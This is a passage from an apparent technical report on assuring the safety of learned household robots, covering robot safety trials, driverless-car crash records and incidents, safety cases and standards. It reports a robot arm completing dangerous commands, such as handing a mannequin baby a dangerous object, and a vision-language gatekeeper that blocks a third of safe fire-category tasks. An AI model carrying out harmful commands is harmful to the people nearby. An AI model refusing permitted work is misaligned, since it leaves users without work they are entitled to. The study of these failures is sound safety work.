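They confirmed this on a physical arm running π₀, with 100 trials per instruction, using harmless substitutes for dangerous materials and a soft mannequin as the baby. After training on safe tasks only, the arm completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the dangerous ones. It handed the mannequin a dangerous object in 82 of 100 trials. Most of its failures on dangerous tasks were probably due to clumsiness, since it failed at the safe ones nearly as often. In simulation, π₀ completed 33% of the dangerous tasks but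 came close to causing harm in 61%. Making robots more skilled reduces accidents such as dropped mugs, but could therefore increase this type of risk.

Chen and colleagues then added examples in which the robot approaches the objects but withdraws. With these, the physical arm completed only 2 of 500 dangerous tasks, while its success on safe tasks stayed about the same. This is a strong result for hazards that the developers have listed and can demonstrate, but it gives less reason to expect the robot to refuse tasks with unlisted hazards. In simulation, the remaining failures were mostly in pairs that looked nearly alike, such as safe and unsafe versions of handing something to a baby.

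They also tested a separate vision-language model as a gatekeeper for simulated tasks. It caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard but no property hazards, such as throwing away a wallet or a ring, and averaged 77% across the seven categories. It also blocked a third of the safe tasks in the fire category. In the worked example, a safeguard that missed 23% of dangerous commands would leave about 230 injuries per million hours, though some of the hazards the model missed, such as losing a ring, would not cause serious injury, and the mix of hazards in a home would differ.

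The company can turn some hazards of meaning into something a simple device can measure. A dispenser can release one dose at the right hour, and a hob can switch itself off when it gets too hot. Both work regardless of how the robot or the woman made the mistake. The robot could also refuse any medicine that did not come from the dispenser. However, each device covers only one listed hazard, and no such device exists for grapes.

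### Robots that fall when they stop

All these safeguards need something safe to do once they take over. *Developing Confidence in Certain Architectures Through Practical Statistical Reasoning*, a summary of Littlewood and Rushby's work, lists a guaranteed safe state among the conditions for their result. An arm on a heavy wheeled base can stop safely during many tasks. A two-legged robot stays upright only by constantly adjusting its balance, so it falls if a safeguard cuts the power.

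Falling can be the most harmful thing a robot does. If a 60-kilogram robot collapses and its centre of mass drops by 70 centimetres, it releases about 410 joules. An arm with an effective mass of 4 kilograms moving at half a metre per second carries half a joule. A force limiter on the arm would not reduce the energy of the fall.

The robot could instead kneel or sit down before it switches off. This takes power, working joints, a clear patch of floor and a controller that can keep its balance on the way down, even if someone has just bumped into it. Such a controller is more complex and harder to verify than the simple backup in the simplex architecture, and on many legged robots it is itself a learned policy. Standards writers are treating robots that balance actively as a separate case. For a household fleet, a wide, heavy base with wheels avoids the problem, but the robot cannot climb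 stairs.

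## Accident and operating records of deployed robots and driverless cars

Driverless cars are the only robots with learned policies that have built up a large accident record in an open environment. Their software is only partly learned, because it combines neural networks with hand-written rules, but streets, like homes, produce situations that no one listed in advance. Waymo, a sister company of Google, has the largest record. It runs about 4,000 cars in more than ten American cities and sells over 500,000 rides a week, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

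### Waymo's crashes and the human benchmark

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five urban areas. It estimates how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, and compares this benchmark with its own crashes, regardless of fault. The crash counts below are calculated from its published percentages, and the upper limits use the same reasoning as the 3/T rule.

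| Outcome | Waymo crashes | 95% upper limit per million miles | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 183 | 0.76 | 3.77 |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | about 80 | 0.36 | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0.029 | 0.21 |
| Death | at least 1 | at least 0.017 | about 0.011 |

The mileage is therefore enough to bound serious injuries well below the human rate, but not deaths. The human figure in the last row is the national average that RAND used. RAND calculated that a fleet would need 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than that average. Waymo's mileage is just short of that, and its record includes a death. *Data*, an Arizona Daily Star article on robotaxi crashes in Phoenix, describes how a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell, and was killed by another car,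 whose driver fled. With one death, Waymo would need about 435 million miles to show the same thing. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to judge deaths separately.

At an average of 25 miles per hour, 271.3 million miles take about 11 million hours, so the upper limit on serious-injury crashes is about 0.7 per million hours. A lower average speed would make this limit lower. If the hours are alike and the crashes independent, a partly learned robot in an open environment has therefore already met a limit as strict as the household fleet's target of one serious injury per million hours.

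Waymo's measured advantage over human drivers depends on how its researchers built the benchmark. They took police-reported crashes and mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, left out freeways, and gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. They counted crashed vehicles rather than crashes, which is the fair comparison for a single Waymo car. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. RAND's deaths per mile don't include this adjustment, so the last row of the table is somewhat biased against Waymo.

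Police never hear about many minor crashes. Waymo's researchers assume that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported and raise the human benchmark to account for them. Without that correction, Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would be 74%. They make no such correction for serious injuries.

The human benchmark also explains most of the difference in Waymo's advantage between cities. Waymo's rate of injury crashes varies little, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. As a result, Waymo's rate is 90% below the benchmark in San Francisco but only 65% below it in Los Angeles.

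The journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* published earlier versions of the comparison, at 7.1 million and 56.7 million miles. In the second, Waymo reports 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. Peer reviewers checked the method, but Waymo's staff did the research. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) is more independent, since IIHS is a research institute funded by insurers. Its researchers read each crash report from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether an ordinary driver would have reported the crash to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles they counted 64 such crashes, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had. The reduction was 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo had 4% more. For crashes with injuries, the overall reduction was 81%, close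 to Waymo's figure.

Critics quoted by Infobae object that the average human driver is easy to outperform. The benchmark includes distracted drivers and old cars, so part of Waymo's advantage may come from automatic braking, which many new cars also have. A Swiss Re and Waymo study of insurance claims partly answers this objection. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than all drivers and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. The drivers of recent models still include drunk and distracted people, and Waymo says nobody has the mileage data to exclude them.

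Koopman objects, also in Infobae, that totals of this kind serve as public relations and play down rare situations and smaller incidents. The following events partly support him, since only one of them would show up clearly in a crash rate.

### The woman under the Cruise car

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, ran into her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car began to pull over, as programmed, and drove about 20 feet with the woman trapped underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

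Drivers know not to move a car that has someone under it, so the hazard was known. Cruise underestimated it by treating pulling over as a safe response without making sure that the car could tell where the person was, so the harm came partly from a safety measure. The company later estimated that a similar event could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At those rates, it had a 61% to 95% chance of driving its first 5 million or so driverless miles without such an event.

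Cruise changed the software in 950 cars so that they would stay where they were after such a collision. California suspended the company's permits within weeks of the collision, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis at the end of 2024. Cruise also admitted giving federal investigators a false report that left out the dragging. Anyone who calculates a failure rate from a manufacturer's reports has to allow for the possibility that they are false or incomplete.

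### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on too early after stopping for such buses. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, attributes this to a software release dated 20 August that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The cars had long had a feature that made them move on if they were blocking a bus or another priority vehicle. After the release, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way, and moved.

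The hazard was again familiar, but it arose in a new way, from an update to a different part of the software. Each part did what its designers intended. An STPA team might have found the conflict by asking when "move out of the way" would be an unsafe command, but it would have had to repeat the analysis for an update that seemed unrelated to school buses.

Waymo noticed the first case of its cars driving around a stopped school bus on 22 September, through its own monitoring. Its engineers found the cause in October, after such cases had become more frequent, and it installed a fix in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. By then the cars had received 12 citations but hit nobody. NHTSA opened its own investigation on 17 October because of media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

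Waymo's cars kept illegally passing school buses after the fix. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the Austin school district had counted 24 violations by mid-January, including one two days before its statement. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), reconstructs that violation. The car stopped correctly and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding.

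The software was right to request a human check, but the check failed. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA opened a further inquiry in November 2026 because most of the violations had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

Human drivers are not a high standard here. Five of them also passed the bus in the January case, and School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) notes that people committed the vast majority of Austin's thousands of violations that school year. Nobody can say whether human drivers or Waymo's cars are worse without knowing how often each encounters a stopped school bus.

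The case also exposes a weakness in the 271-million-mile record. Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases, arguing that splitting them would leave too little data. The faulty release was in wide use for about seven weeks before the fix began. Infobae gives a rate of two million miles a week, so a release would cover about 14 million miles in that time. Even with no serious injuries, that distance would support an upper limit no lower than 0.21 per million miles, which is the human rate. The combined record is strong evidence that Waymo's way of developing and checking software has produced safe releases so far, but much weaker evidence that the release now on the road is safe.

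### Floods, roadworks and a child near a school

The Head Topics news summary *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* reports that in April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio detected that the water on a flooded stretch of road might be too deep, but slowed down and drove in instead of stopping. Waymo removed roads with a high flood risk from its service area while it worked on a technical fix. The same article reports that cars entered closed construction zones at least 13 times within five weeks. In May, according to the Arizona Daily Star, Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to deal with construction sites, although no crash in Phoenix had involved a construction site.

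Floods and roadworks are well-known driving hazards, but Waymo had apparently overestimated how well its cars would handle them. Its first correction was to shrink the operating domain, which is sensible when a map can show the hazard. A household robot company could likewise bar its robots from the stairs, but it could not use a map to keep them away from everything a toddler might choke on.

In January a Waymo car hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off, causing minor injuries. NHTSA is examining whether the car was cautious enough for the time and place. This hazard was also known, but it is still unclear how slowly a car should drive past a school when it has not yet detected anyone in the road.

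### The power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's cars were already designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go, a precaution from the company's early days.

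The procedure had worked in smaller outages. Waymo told the California regulator that the cars had no notable problems at first that afternoon. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual number, the assistants fell behind, and some cars stood still at intersections waiting for answers. The company suspended its service 55 minutes later.

A spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 robotaxis had entered the affected area, and some stalled more than once. According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, a city emergency dispatcher waited 53 minutes on Waymo's first-responder hotline. San Francisco reported three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response. According to SFCTA, the county's transport authority, Waymo apologised at a hearing in March and agreed with city officials that first responders were relied on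 too much to move stalled cars. The officials said moving them was not the city's responsibility.

Waymo had a tested response to dark traffic signals but had underestimated the chance that hundreds of cars would need help at once. Koopman, quoted in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, called it an "operational management failure". Waymo responded by sending its cars information about regional outages, so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively, and by revising its emergency plans.

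A calculation with invented numbers shows how such a weakness stays hidden. Suppose 20 assistants each answer one request a minute, or 1,200 an hour in total. On an ordinary evening, 800 cars that each request help once an hour rarely have to wait. If all 800 request help in the same minute, the last car waits 40 minutes. Records from years of ordinary evenings would not show this delay, because it depends on how many cars request help at once.

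### Why a shared policy makes failures dependent

A thousand human drivers who meet a dark traffic light will respond in many different ways. Some will make mistakes, but seldom the same one. A thousand cars with the same software will tend to respond alike, and they also share map data, remote assistants and update servers. All 3,067 cars in the school-bus recall had the defect. (They also all had the fix 12 days after its release began, which no training campaign for human drivers could match.)

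The usual confidence limits, such as the intervals Waymo calculates from the Poisson distribution, treat crashes as independent. This is a fair approximation for ordinary collisions, because a driver who runs a red light in Phoenix has no effect on traffic in Atlanta, but it fails for anything that affects many cars at once.

Some events, such as a faulty update or the failure of a central server, could reach every home on the same day and make the robots dangerous. Evidence about how often such events happen grows with the length of time the fleet is observed, not with the number of robots. If the full household fleet runs for eight weeks without an injury, it seems to meet its target, but the company has watched for these events for only eight weeks. By the 3/T rule, eight weeks without one excludes only rates above 20 a year.

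If each event seriously injured one user in a thousand, it would cause 10 injuries, and 20 events a year would cause 200, ten times what the target allows. The calculation that assumes independence would still give an upper limit of 20 injuries a year. To bring the limit for fleet-wide events alone down to 20 injuries a year, the company would have to go a year and a half without such an event. Doubling the number of robots would not shorten this wait and would double the injuries from each event.

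The company can reduce the dependence. It can release each update to a hundred homes first and to the rest over several weeks, which limits the damage from a bad update and gives the company time to notice it. It can make sure the robots reach a safe state without a network connection or a human assistant. It can also rehearse, for example by having every robot call for help in the same minute when nobody is relying on the robots. These measures don't remove causes outside the company's control, such as a heatwave or a power cut, but a rehearsal would at least have exposed a queue like the one in San Francisco.

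### Injuries from robots with arms and legs

For robots with arms, the best records come from factories. Researchers at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health counted 41 deaths at work involving robots between 1992 and 2017. Most of the robots were fixed in place, and many of the victims were doing maintenance. Since 2015, American employers have had to report every amputation and hospitalization caused by an injury at work. An analysis of those reports up to 2022 found 77 accidents with robots. Fixed robots mainly crushed or cut off fingers and broke bones in the head and torso, while mobile robots mainly broke legs and feet.

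These counts show how robots hurt people, and that workers who step inside the fence for repairs are at particular risk. They do not give an injury rate. The International Federation of Robotics publishes how many industrial robots are installed, but not how long they run or how much of that time someone is within reach. Most industrial robots also repeat programmed movements behind barriers, so even a good rate would be of little use in estimating the risk from a learned policy in a kitchen.

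Evidence about humanoid robots is thinner and consists mostly of videos and allegations. In February 2025 a humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree lurched towards spectators at a festival, and security staff pulled it back. A video from May 2025 shows another Unitree robot flailing its arms and legs while hanging from a small crane, as two men back away. In November 2025 a former head of product safety at Figure sued the company, claiming that it had fired him for warning that its robots could fracture a human skull. He also claimed that one of the robots had malfunctioned and cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure denied his account.

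Incidents like these confirm that such robots can move violently without warning, which could already be inferred from their motors. The incidents don't establish whether this happens once in a thousand hours or once in a million. Counting videos doesn't reveal the rate either, because footage of failures spreads more widely than footage of uneventful operation.

Calculating an injury rate requires both the number of injuries and the hours in which they could have happened. Figure's 1,250 hours at a BMW plant are a rare published example of operating hours, and they cover one task behind barriers. Makers more often announce how many robots they have shipped. American companies must report driverless car crashes, but publishing mileage is voluntary. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo because the other companies, including Cruise and Zoox, did not publish their mileage. Those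 companies had 70 police-reportable crashes between them, but nobody outside the companies can tell whether that is high for the distance they drove.

### Learning from accidents that almost happened

Aviation and the nuclear industry have long had too few accidents to learn from, so they also study precursors, which are recorded events that could have become accidents but did not. Both industries missed important precursors in the 1970s. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly cleared the ridge. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency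 cooling. They recovered in time. Eighteen months later, much the same sequence melted part of the core at Three Mile Island.

American aviation responded with the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send reports of mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes their names before analysts look for patterns in the reports. NASA runs the system because it has no power to punish anyone, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. The reports are useful for finding new kinds of problems, but because reporting is voluntary, they are a poor basis for estimating how common each problem is.

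The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's precursor programme, which began in 1979, adds the missing arithmetic. Plants must report specified failures and unsafe conditions. For each report, analysts set the failed equipment to "failed" in a risk model of that plant and calculate the chance that the event would have gone on to damage the core. They class it as a precursor if that chance was at least one in a million, and as a significant one at one in a thousand. In 2002 inspectors at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten a hole in the reactor vessel's lid down to a thin steel lining. The analysts put the chance of core damage at about 6 in 1,000. Adding up such chances over all reports gives an estimate of the accident rate:

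accident rate ≈ (sum of the chances that each precursor would have become an accident) / (operating time).

The household robot company could do the same. The tea robot's fault tree, with spills in 3 of 100,000 deliveries, predicts about one scald a year across the fleet. If technicians found 50 robots each month whose sensor had been dead for the last 100 deliveries, each would be a precursor with a 0.3% chance of a scald. That makes 0.15 expected scalds a month, or 1.8 a year. The company would learn within months that its model was too optimistic, probably before anyone was scalded.

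Precursor analysis also covers part of λᵤ, the risk from unlisted hazards, because analysts who know what the sensor's failure can lead to do not need to have foreseen its cause. But they still rely on a model to estimate the probability of the rest of the sequence. If steam disables the camera whenever it disables the sensor, the 0.3% estimate is too low. And if accidents come from a great many unrelated situations, each very rare, most will have had no recorded precursor.

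Driverless-car reporting does not yet support this kind of analysis. The federal rules are about crashes, so they do not cover a car that drives past a school bus without touching anyone. Those cases became public through the school district's cameras and the press. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that after the power cut, Waymo declined to tell the regulator how many cars had stalled, calling the number a trade secret. Cruise could have reviewed each time a car moved off after a collision and asked where the other person was.

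Robots with arms and legs don't have even an equivalent of the crash reports for driverless cars. An American manufacturer must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission about a defect that could create a substantial risk of injury, but it doesn't have to report every near miss or tell anyone how many hours its robots have operated. A useful report would record each emergency stop, hard contact and dropped hot or heavy object, how close the nearest person was, which safeguards worked, which software version was running, and how many hours the robots had worked. Most of this is already in a robot's logs, but some of it would come from cameras in bedrooms and bathrooms. Customers will have good reasons to refuse to share it unless someone other than the company removes whatever identifies them, as is done with pilots' reports.

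## Safety cases and the approval of learned robots

Before launch, the household robot company will have hazard lists, trial results, simulations, proofs about its force limiter and logs from its test robots. No formula combines this evidence, because a proof about braking distance and a count of folded shirts have no common unit. Many industries therefore use a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The company writes the case, and an assessor or regulator looks for its weak points.

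### Claims, evidence and doubts

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for the safety cases of autonomous systems that use machine learning. In their method, a claim is a statement about the system, evidence is factual material such as test results, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. "The robot is adequately safe" is too vague to test, so the writer of the safety case breaks it into narrower claims until evidence can directly support or refute each one.

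Splitting a claim into smaller claims needs its own justification, which Bloomfield and colleagues require the writer to give in a separate "side claim". Suppose the company splits "the robot serves tea safely" into "it does not spill tea on anyone" and "it does not hit anyone". The side claim must then justify that serving tea can't hurt people in any other way. In an open environment, the side claim is likely to be the weakest part of the case, because it amounts to claiming that λᵤ, the injury rate from unlisted hazards, is negligible.

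The writer also records defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the case. Some are evidence that a claim is false, such as a video of the robot dropping a mug. Others only weaken the support for a claim, such as the discovery that every mug in the trials had a handle. The company can answer a defeater with new evidence or a design change, or accept it as a remaining doubt. To find more defeaters, it can ask someone to write a counter-case arguing that the robot is dangerous. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that how to calculate the remaining confidence is still a research topic, and that engineers often just judge whether a doubt still matters.

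UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products that Koopman helped to write, lists topics that a safety case must address, so a company can learn from problems others have already met. AMLAS, from the University of York, covers only the learned component, from its safety requirements through data and training to deployment. York's companion method, SACE, covers the whole system in its surroundings, including its behavior outside its operating domain. Under Assurance 2.0, by Bloomfield and Rushby, work on the safety case can stop only when no credible doubt remains that would change the decision.

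### A short case for the tea robot

Suppose the company has run 100 test robots for a year. A much simplified case for its target of one serious injury per million robot-hours might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Recorded doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Listed hazards cause at most 0.4 serious injuries per million hours | FMEA, HAZOP, STPA and fault trees | A second team might calculate 4 |
| The arm cannot hit or press hard enough to injure anyone | 3,000 staged tests of the force limiter without a failure | The hand may be holding a fork |
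| Spilled tea cannot scald | Lidded cup and temperature sensor | Steam may disable the sensor |
| Unlisted hazards cause at most 0.6 serious injuries per million hours | 200,000 hours without an injury | By the 3/T rule, this supports only a limit of 15 |
| The robots on sale behave like those in the tests | Frozen policy, with repeat tests after each update | An update may affect tasks that nobody retested |

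The company could resolve the doubt about steam by testing the sensor in steam or by using a kettle that never gets hot enough to scald. The doubt about unlisted hazards is much harder to resolve because the evidence falls short by a factor of 25. The case would therefore fail, but the regulator could see why. If the company left out the claim about unlisted hazards, the case would look stronger even though the robot was no safer.

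### What a small doubt does to a bound

When Britain licensed the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s, the software that shuts it down was supposed to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Experts couldn't agree that the evidence gave enough confidence in this figure. A review then found that one failure in 1,000 would be sufficient, partly because the plant could rely more on a simpler backup system, and the regulators accepted the software on that basis.

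Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, recall that some people at the time reasoned roughly as follows: we are fairly sure of one in 10,000, so if we claim only one in 1,000, we can treat that as certain. They worked out when this is justified. Suppose an engineer has confidence 1 − x that a system's failure probability is at most y. If the engineer is right, the failure probability is y at worst. If the engineer is wrong, the system might fail every time. The worst-case probability of failure on the next demand is therefore

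(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy.

To treat a risk bound of one in 1,000 as certain, the engineer needs about 99.91% confidence that the risk is no more than one in 10,000.

| Confidence in "at most 1 in 10,000" | Worst-case failure probability |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 10 |
| 99% | 1 in 99 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 909 |
| 99.91% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 99.99% | 1 in 5,000 |

The result cannot be smaller than the doubt x. This limit applies to every bound that depends on assumptions, including confidence limits from trials, estimates from simulations and proofs about safeguards. If a calculation shows that two safeguards fail together once in 10,000 demands, but there is a 1% chance that they share a hidden weakness, the worst case is one joint failure in 99 demands. Doubts also add up, so five assumptions that each have a 1% chance of being false can leave a total doubt of 5%.

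Suppose the company has an argument that its robots cause at most 0.5 serious injuries per million hours, half its target. If each robot-hour counts as one demand, the company would need 99.99995% confidence in that argument to treat meeting the target as certain. Nobody can be that confident that next year's customers will resemble the people in the trials.

But the worst case here is a robot that seriously injures someone every hour, which is far-fetched. If the company can show that the rate would be at most z even if its argument were wrong, the worst-case average falls to (1 − x)y + xz. With 99% confidence in the argument, the fleet meets its target if z is at most about 50 injuries per million hours. With 90% confidence, z can be at most 5.5. A light arm and a lidded cup reduce z whichever assumption is false, so they are especially useful when the company does not know where its argument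 is weak.

Experience without failures also helps, because a very dangerous system would probably have failed already. Bishop and colleagues give the example of an engineer who is 99% confident that a system fails at most once in 2,000 demands. The worst case is one failure in 95 demands at first, but about one in 1,750 after only 50 demands without a failure. The same method gives these figures for the company's argument for 0.5 injuries per million hours:

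| Doubt about the argument | Injury-free hours until the worst-case average is 1 per million | 100 test robots |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7,400 | 2 weeks |
| 10% | 79,000 | 5 months |
| 50% | 560,000 | almost 3 years |

These times are much shorter than the 15 years that the 3/T rule requires, partly because the company starts with some confidence and partly because the requirement is weaker. An average of one per million still leaves some chance that the true rate is far higher.

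Injury-free hours also remove doubts only about problems that would have shown up during those hours. Bishop and colleagues assume that the demands on the system represent real use and that someone detects every failure. If the company is mainly unsure whether later customers' homes will differ from the first ones, injury-free hours in the first homes do little to reduce that doubt.

### Starting small

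An airliner type may make hundreds of millions of flights over its lifetime, but only about a thousand test flights before certification. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) suggests a way to justify certification anyway. The regulator initially needs confidence only in the first six months of service, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without a failure, they become evidence for the next six months, when the fleet is larger.

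How fast the fleet can grow depends on the experience so far. Suppose the company is 90% confident that its force limiter has no design faults, and knows nothing about how often the limiter would fail if it had one. In the worst case, the probability that it gets through the next stage without a failure is:

| Demands in the next stage, compared with all failure-free demands so far | Probability of no failure |
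|---|---|
| No experience so far | 90% |
| Ten times as many | 92.7% |
| Equally many | 97.4% |
| A tenth as many | 99.6% |

Expanding tenfold at each stage therefore wastes most of the benefit of going slowly.

Nobody could plausibly be 90% confident that a learned policy has no faults. The staged scheme by Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini requires only some confidence that failures are rare, because it uses conservative Bayesian inference to predict failure-free operation over a limited period. Salako and Muhammad call this scheme "confidence bootstrapping". If that confidence were misplaced and the household robots' true rate were five serious injuries per million hours, 100 robots would cause about one serious injury in their first year, while the full fleet would cause 100.

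The first stage should be small but varied. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues found that failure-free experience in one setting raises confidence about another only up to a limit. A company that starts only in tidy flats could run its robots for years and still know little about how they would perform in homes with toddlers. It would learn more by including some of those homes from the start, with stricter limits on what the robots may do there.

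Staged deployment also needs a plan for reversing it. UL 4600 calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether a claim in the safety case is still true. For example, the company might claim that its robots make at most one hard contact with a person per 1,000 hours. With 1,000 robots in use, that would mean up to about 38 such contacts a week, and an update that doubled the number would be obvious within a week or two. The same doubling in serious injuries, from the target rate of two a year to four, would take much longer to detect. The company should decide before launch which readings will make it withdraw an update, return to an earlier stage or stop the robots, because stopping will look more expensive once thousands of customers have paid.

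Indicators reveal only the problems they measure, and the company will not have written any for hazards missing from its list. It can partly fix this by counting the hazardous situations that the list did not include. If that count stays high from one stage to the next, the fleet should not grow, even if nobody has been hurt.

### Aviation's rules for machine learning

Aviation still has no finished development standard for machine learning, but SAE International and the European standards body EUROCAE are drafting one together. According to their presentation on the draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue covers only models that learn from labelled examples before deployment and then stay fixed. It also excludes any function above assurance level C, the level for "major" failures. The committee received about 1,800 comments in its first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026.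 The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now gives a target of 31 December 2026 for the standard and mid-2027 for a separate study of reinforcement learning.

A household robot's policy would not qualify, because a failure could seriously injure a small number of people. Aviation classes such a failure as "hazardous", which requires level B. Imitation learning might fit the draft's limit on training methods, but further training by trial and error would not.

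*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* describes similar restrictions at the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which initially accepts no machine-learning components at levels A or B. EASA also does not allow a lower level merely because the learned component is a small part of a larger system. The FAA prefers to learn from individual applications, starting with low-risk ones. One of these is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots, who can ignore it.

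One objective in EASA's guidance comes close to requiring a number for situations nobody has tested. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that applicants must provide quantifiable generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a model may perform on new data than on the data used to develop it. Like the PAC-Bayes bounds for new environments, these bounds may be too loose to be useful for a large network. They also don't cover a change in surroundings or measure how badly an error might hurt someone.

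In June, EASA (2026) opened a proposed third issue of its concept paper for comment. It would extend the guidance to more autonomous systems by adding reinforcement learning and operations in which the human user is remote or absent. A separate proposal from November 2025 would turn EASA's principles into detailed specifications. EASA expects these to maintain the current level of safety, but its summary of the proposal contains no accident rate. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that comments on this proposal closed in March, that responses were still pending in September, and that a further proposal for specific areas of aviation will follow.

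In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests questions for regulators to ask applicants, including what the system should not be used for, whether the tests cover abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how the operator will detect unexpected behaviour after deployment. A regulator of household robots could use almost the same list, but would still have to decide which answers are good enough.

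### Rules for cars and household robots

For cars, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends existing safety standards to artificial intelligence. Developers have to argue that the AI is safe enough and work out the targets for their own system. ISO 13482, first published in 2014, covers personal care robots, including mobile servants. Manufacturers have to assess listed types of hazard and make safety functions, such as emergency stops, sufficiently reliable. A common reliability level for these functions allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. The fleet's target is the same number, but this level covers only failures of the safety function, so a robot could meet it and still endanger a toddler by serving grapes, which are a choking hazard.

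ISO 25785-1 will be a standard for robots that have to balance. ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026) reports that work officially began in May 2025, more than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part, and they aim to publish around May 2028. Because the experts could not easily agree on what counts as a humanoid, they chose to cover any industrial mobile robot that may fall over when it loses power. The standard would not cover a two-legged robot in a home.

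Manufacturers are developing their own protections. Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* describes an 80-kilogram robot whose maker says it will try to regain its balance after a fault and, if it cannot, collapse onto itself. Mint also quotes an Nvidia director as saying that a robot's "safety brain" and "functional brain" need to communicate often. That communication could prevent needless stops, but an assessor would have to check that a fault in the functional brain cannot cause errors in the safety brain.

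China's first six national standards for humanoid robots take effect on 1 April 2027. They are meant to cover tasks such as picking up a glass of water and handing it to a seated person two metres away, which is close to the tea example. According to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), the standards recommend a top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people and require a robot to grasp rigid objects successfully at least 90% of the time, and soft or fragile ones at least 85%. The head of standards at the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, which led the drafting of the part on motion control, calls these figures minimum requirements. A household robot that only just met the grasping requirements would fail at least twice an hour on average if it did 20 tasks an hour. The speed limit also does little to reduce the danger from falls. A 60-kilogram robot walking at 0.5 metres per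 second has 7.5 joules of kinetic energy, but would release about 410 joules if it collapsed.

*Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (Jin, 2026) describes another new performance standard, which tests how well walking robots handle stairs, slopes and obstacles. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrate on physical safety and fewer on standards, which lag behind the technology.

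The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires that machines with self-evolving behaviour not act beyond their defined task and movement space. This is easy to check for a welding arm but hard for a robot that accepts any spoken request. An independent body must assess any self-evolving system that performs a safety function. A robot with a learned policy and a conventional force limiter may avoid that assessment, which gives manufacturers a good reason to keep machine learning out of their safeguards.

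| Text | Status at the end of 2026 | Relevant figures |
|---|---|---|
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft | No injury rate; nothing above level C |
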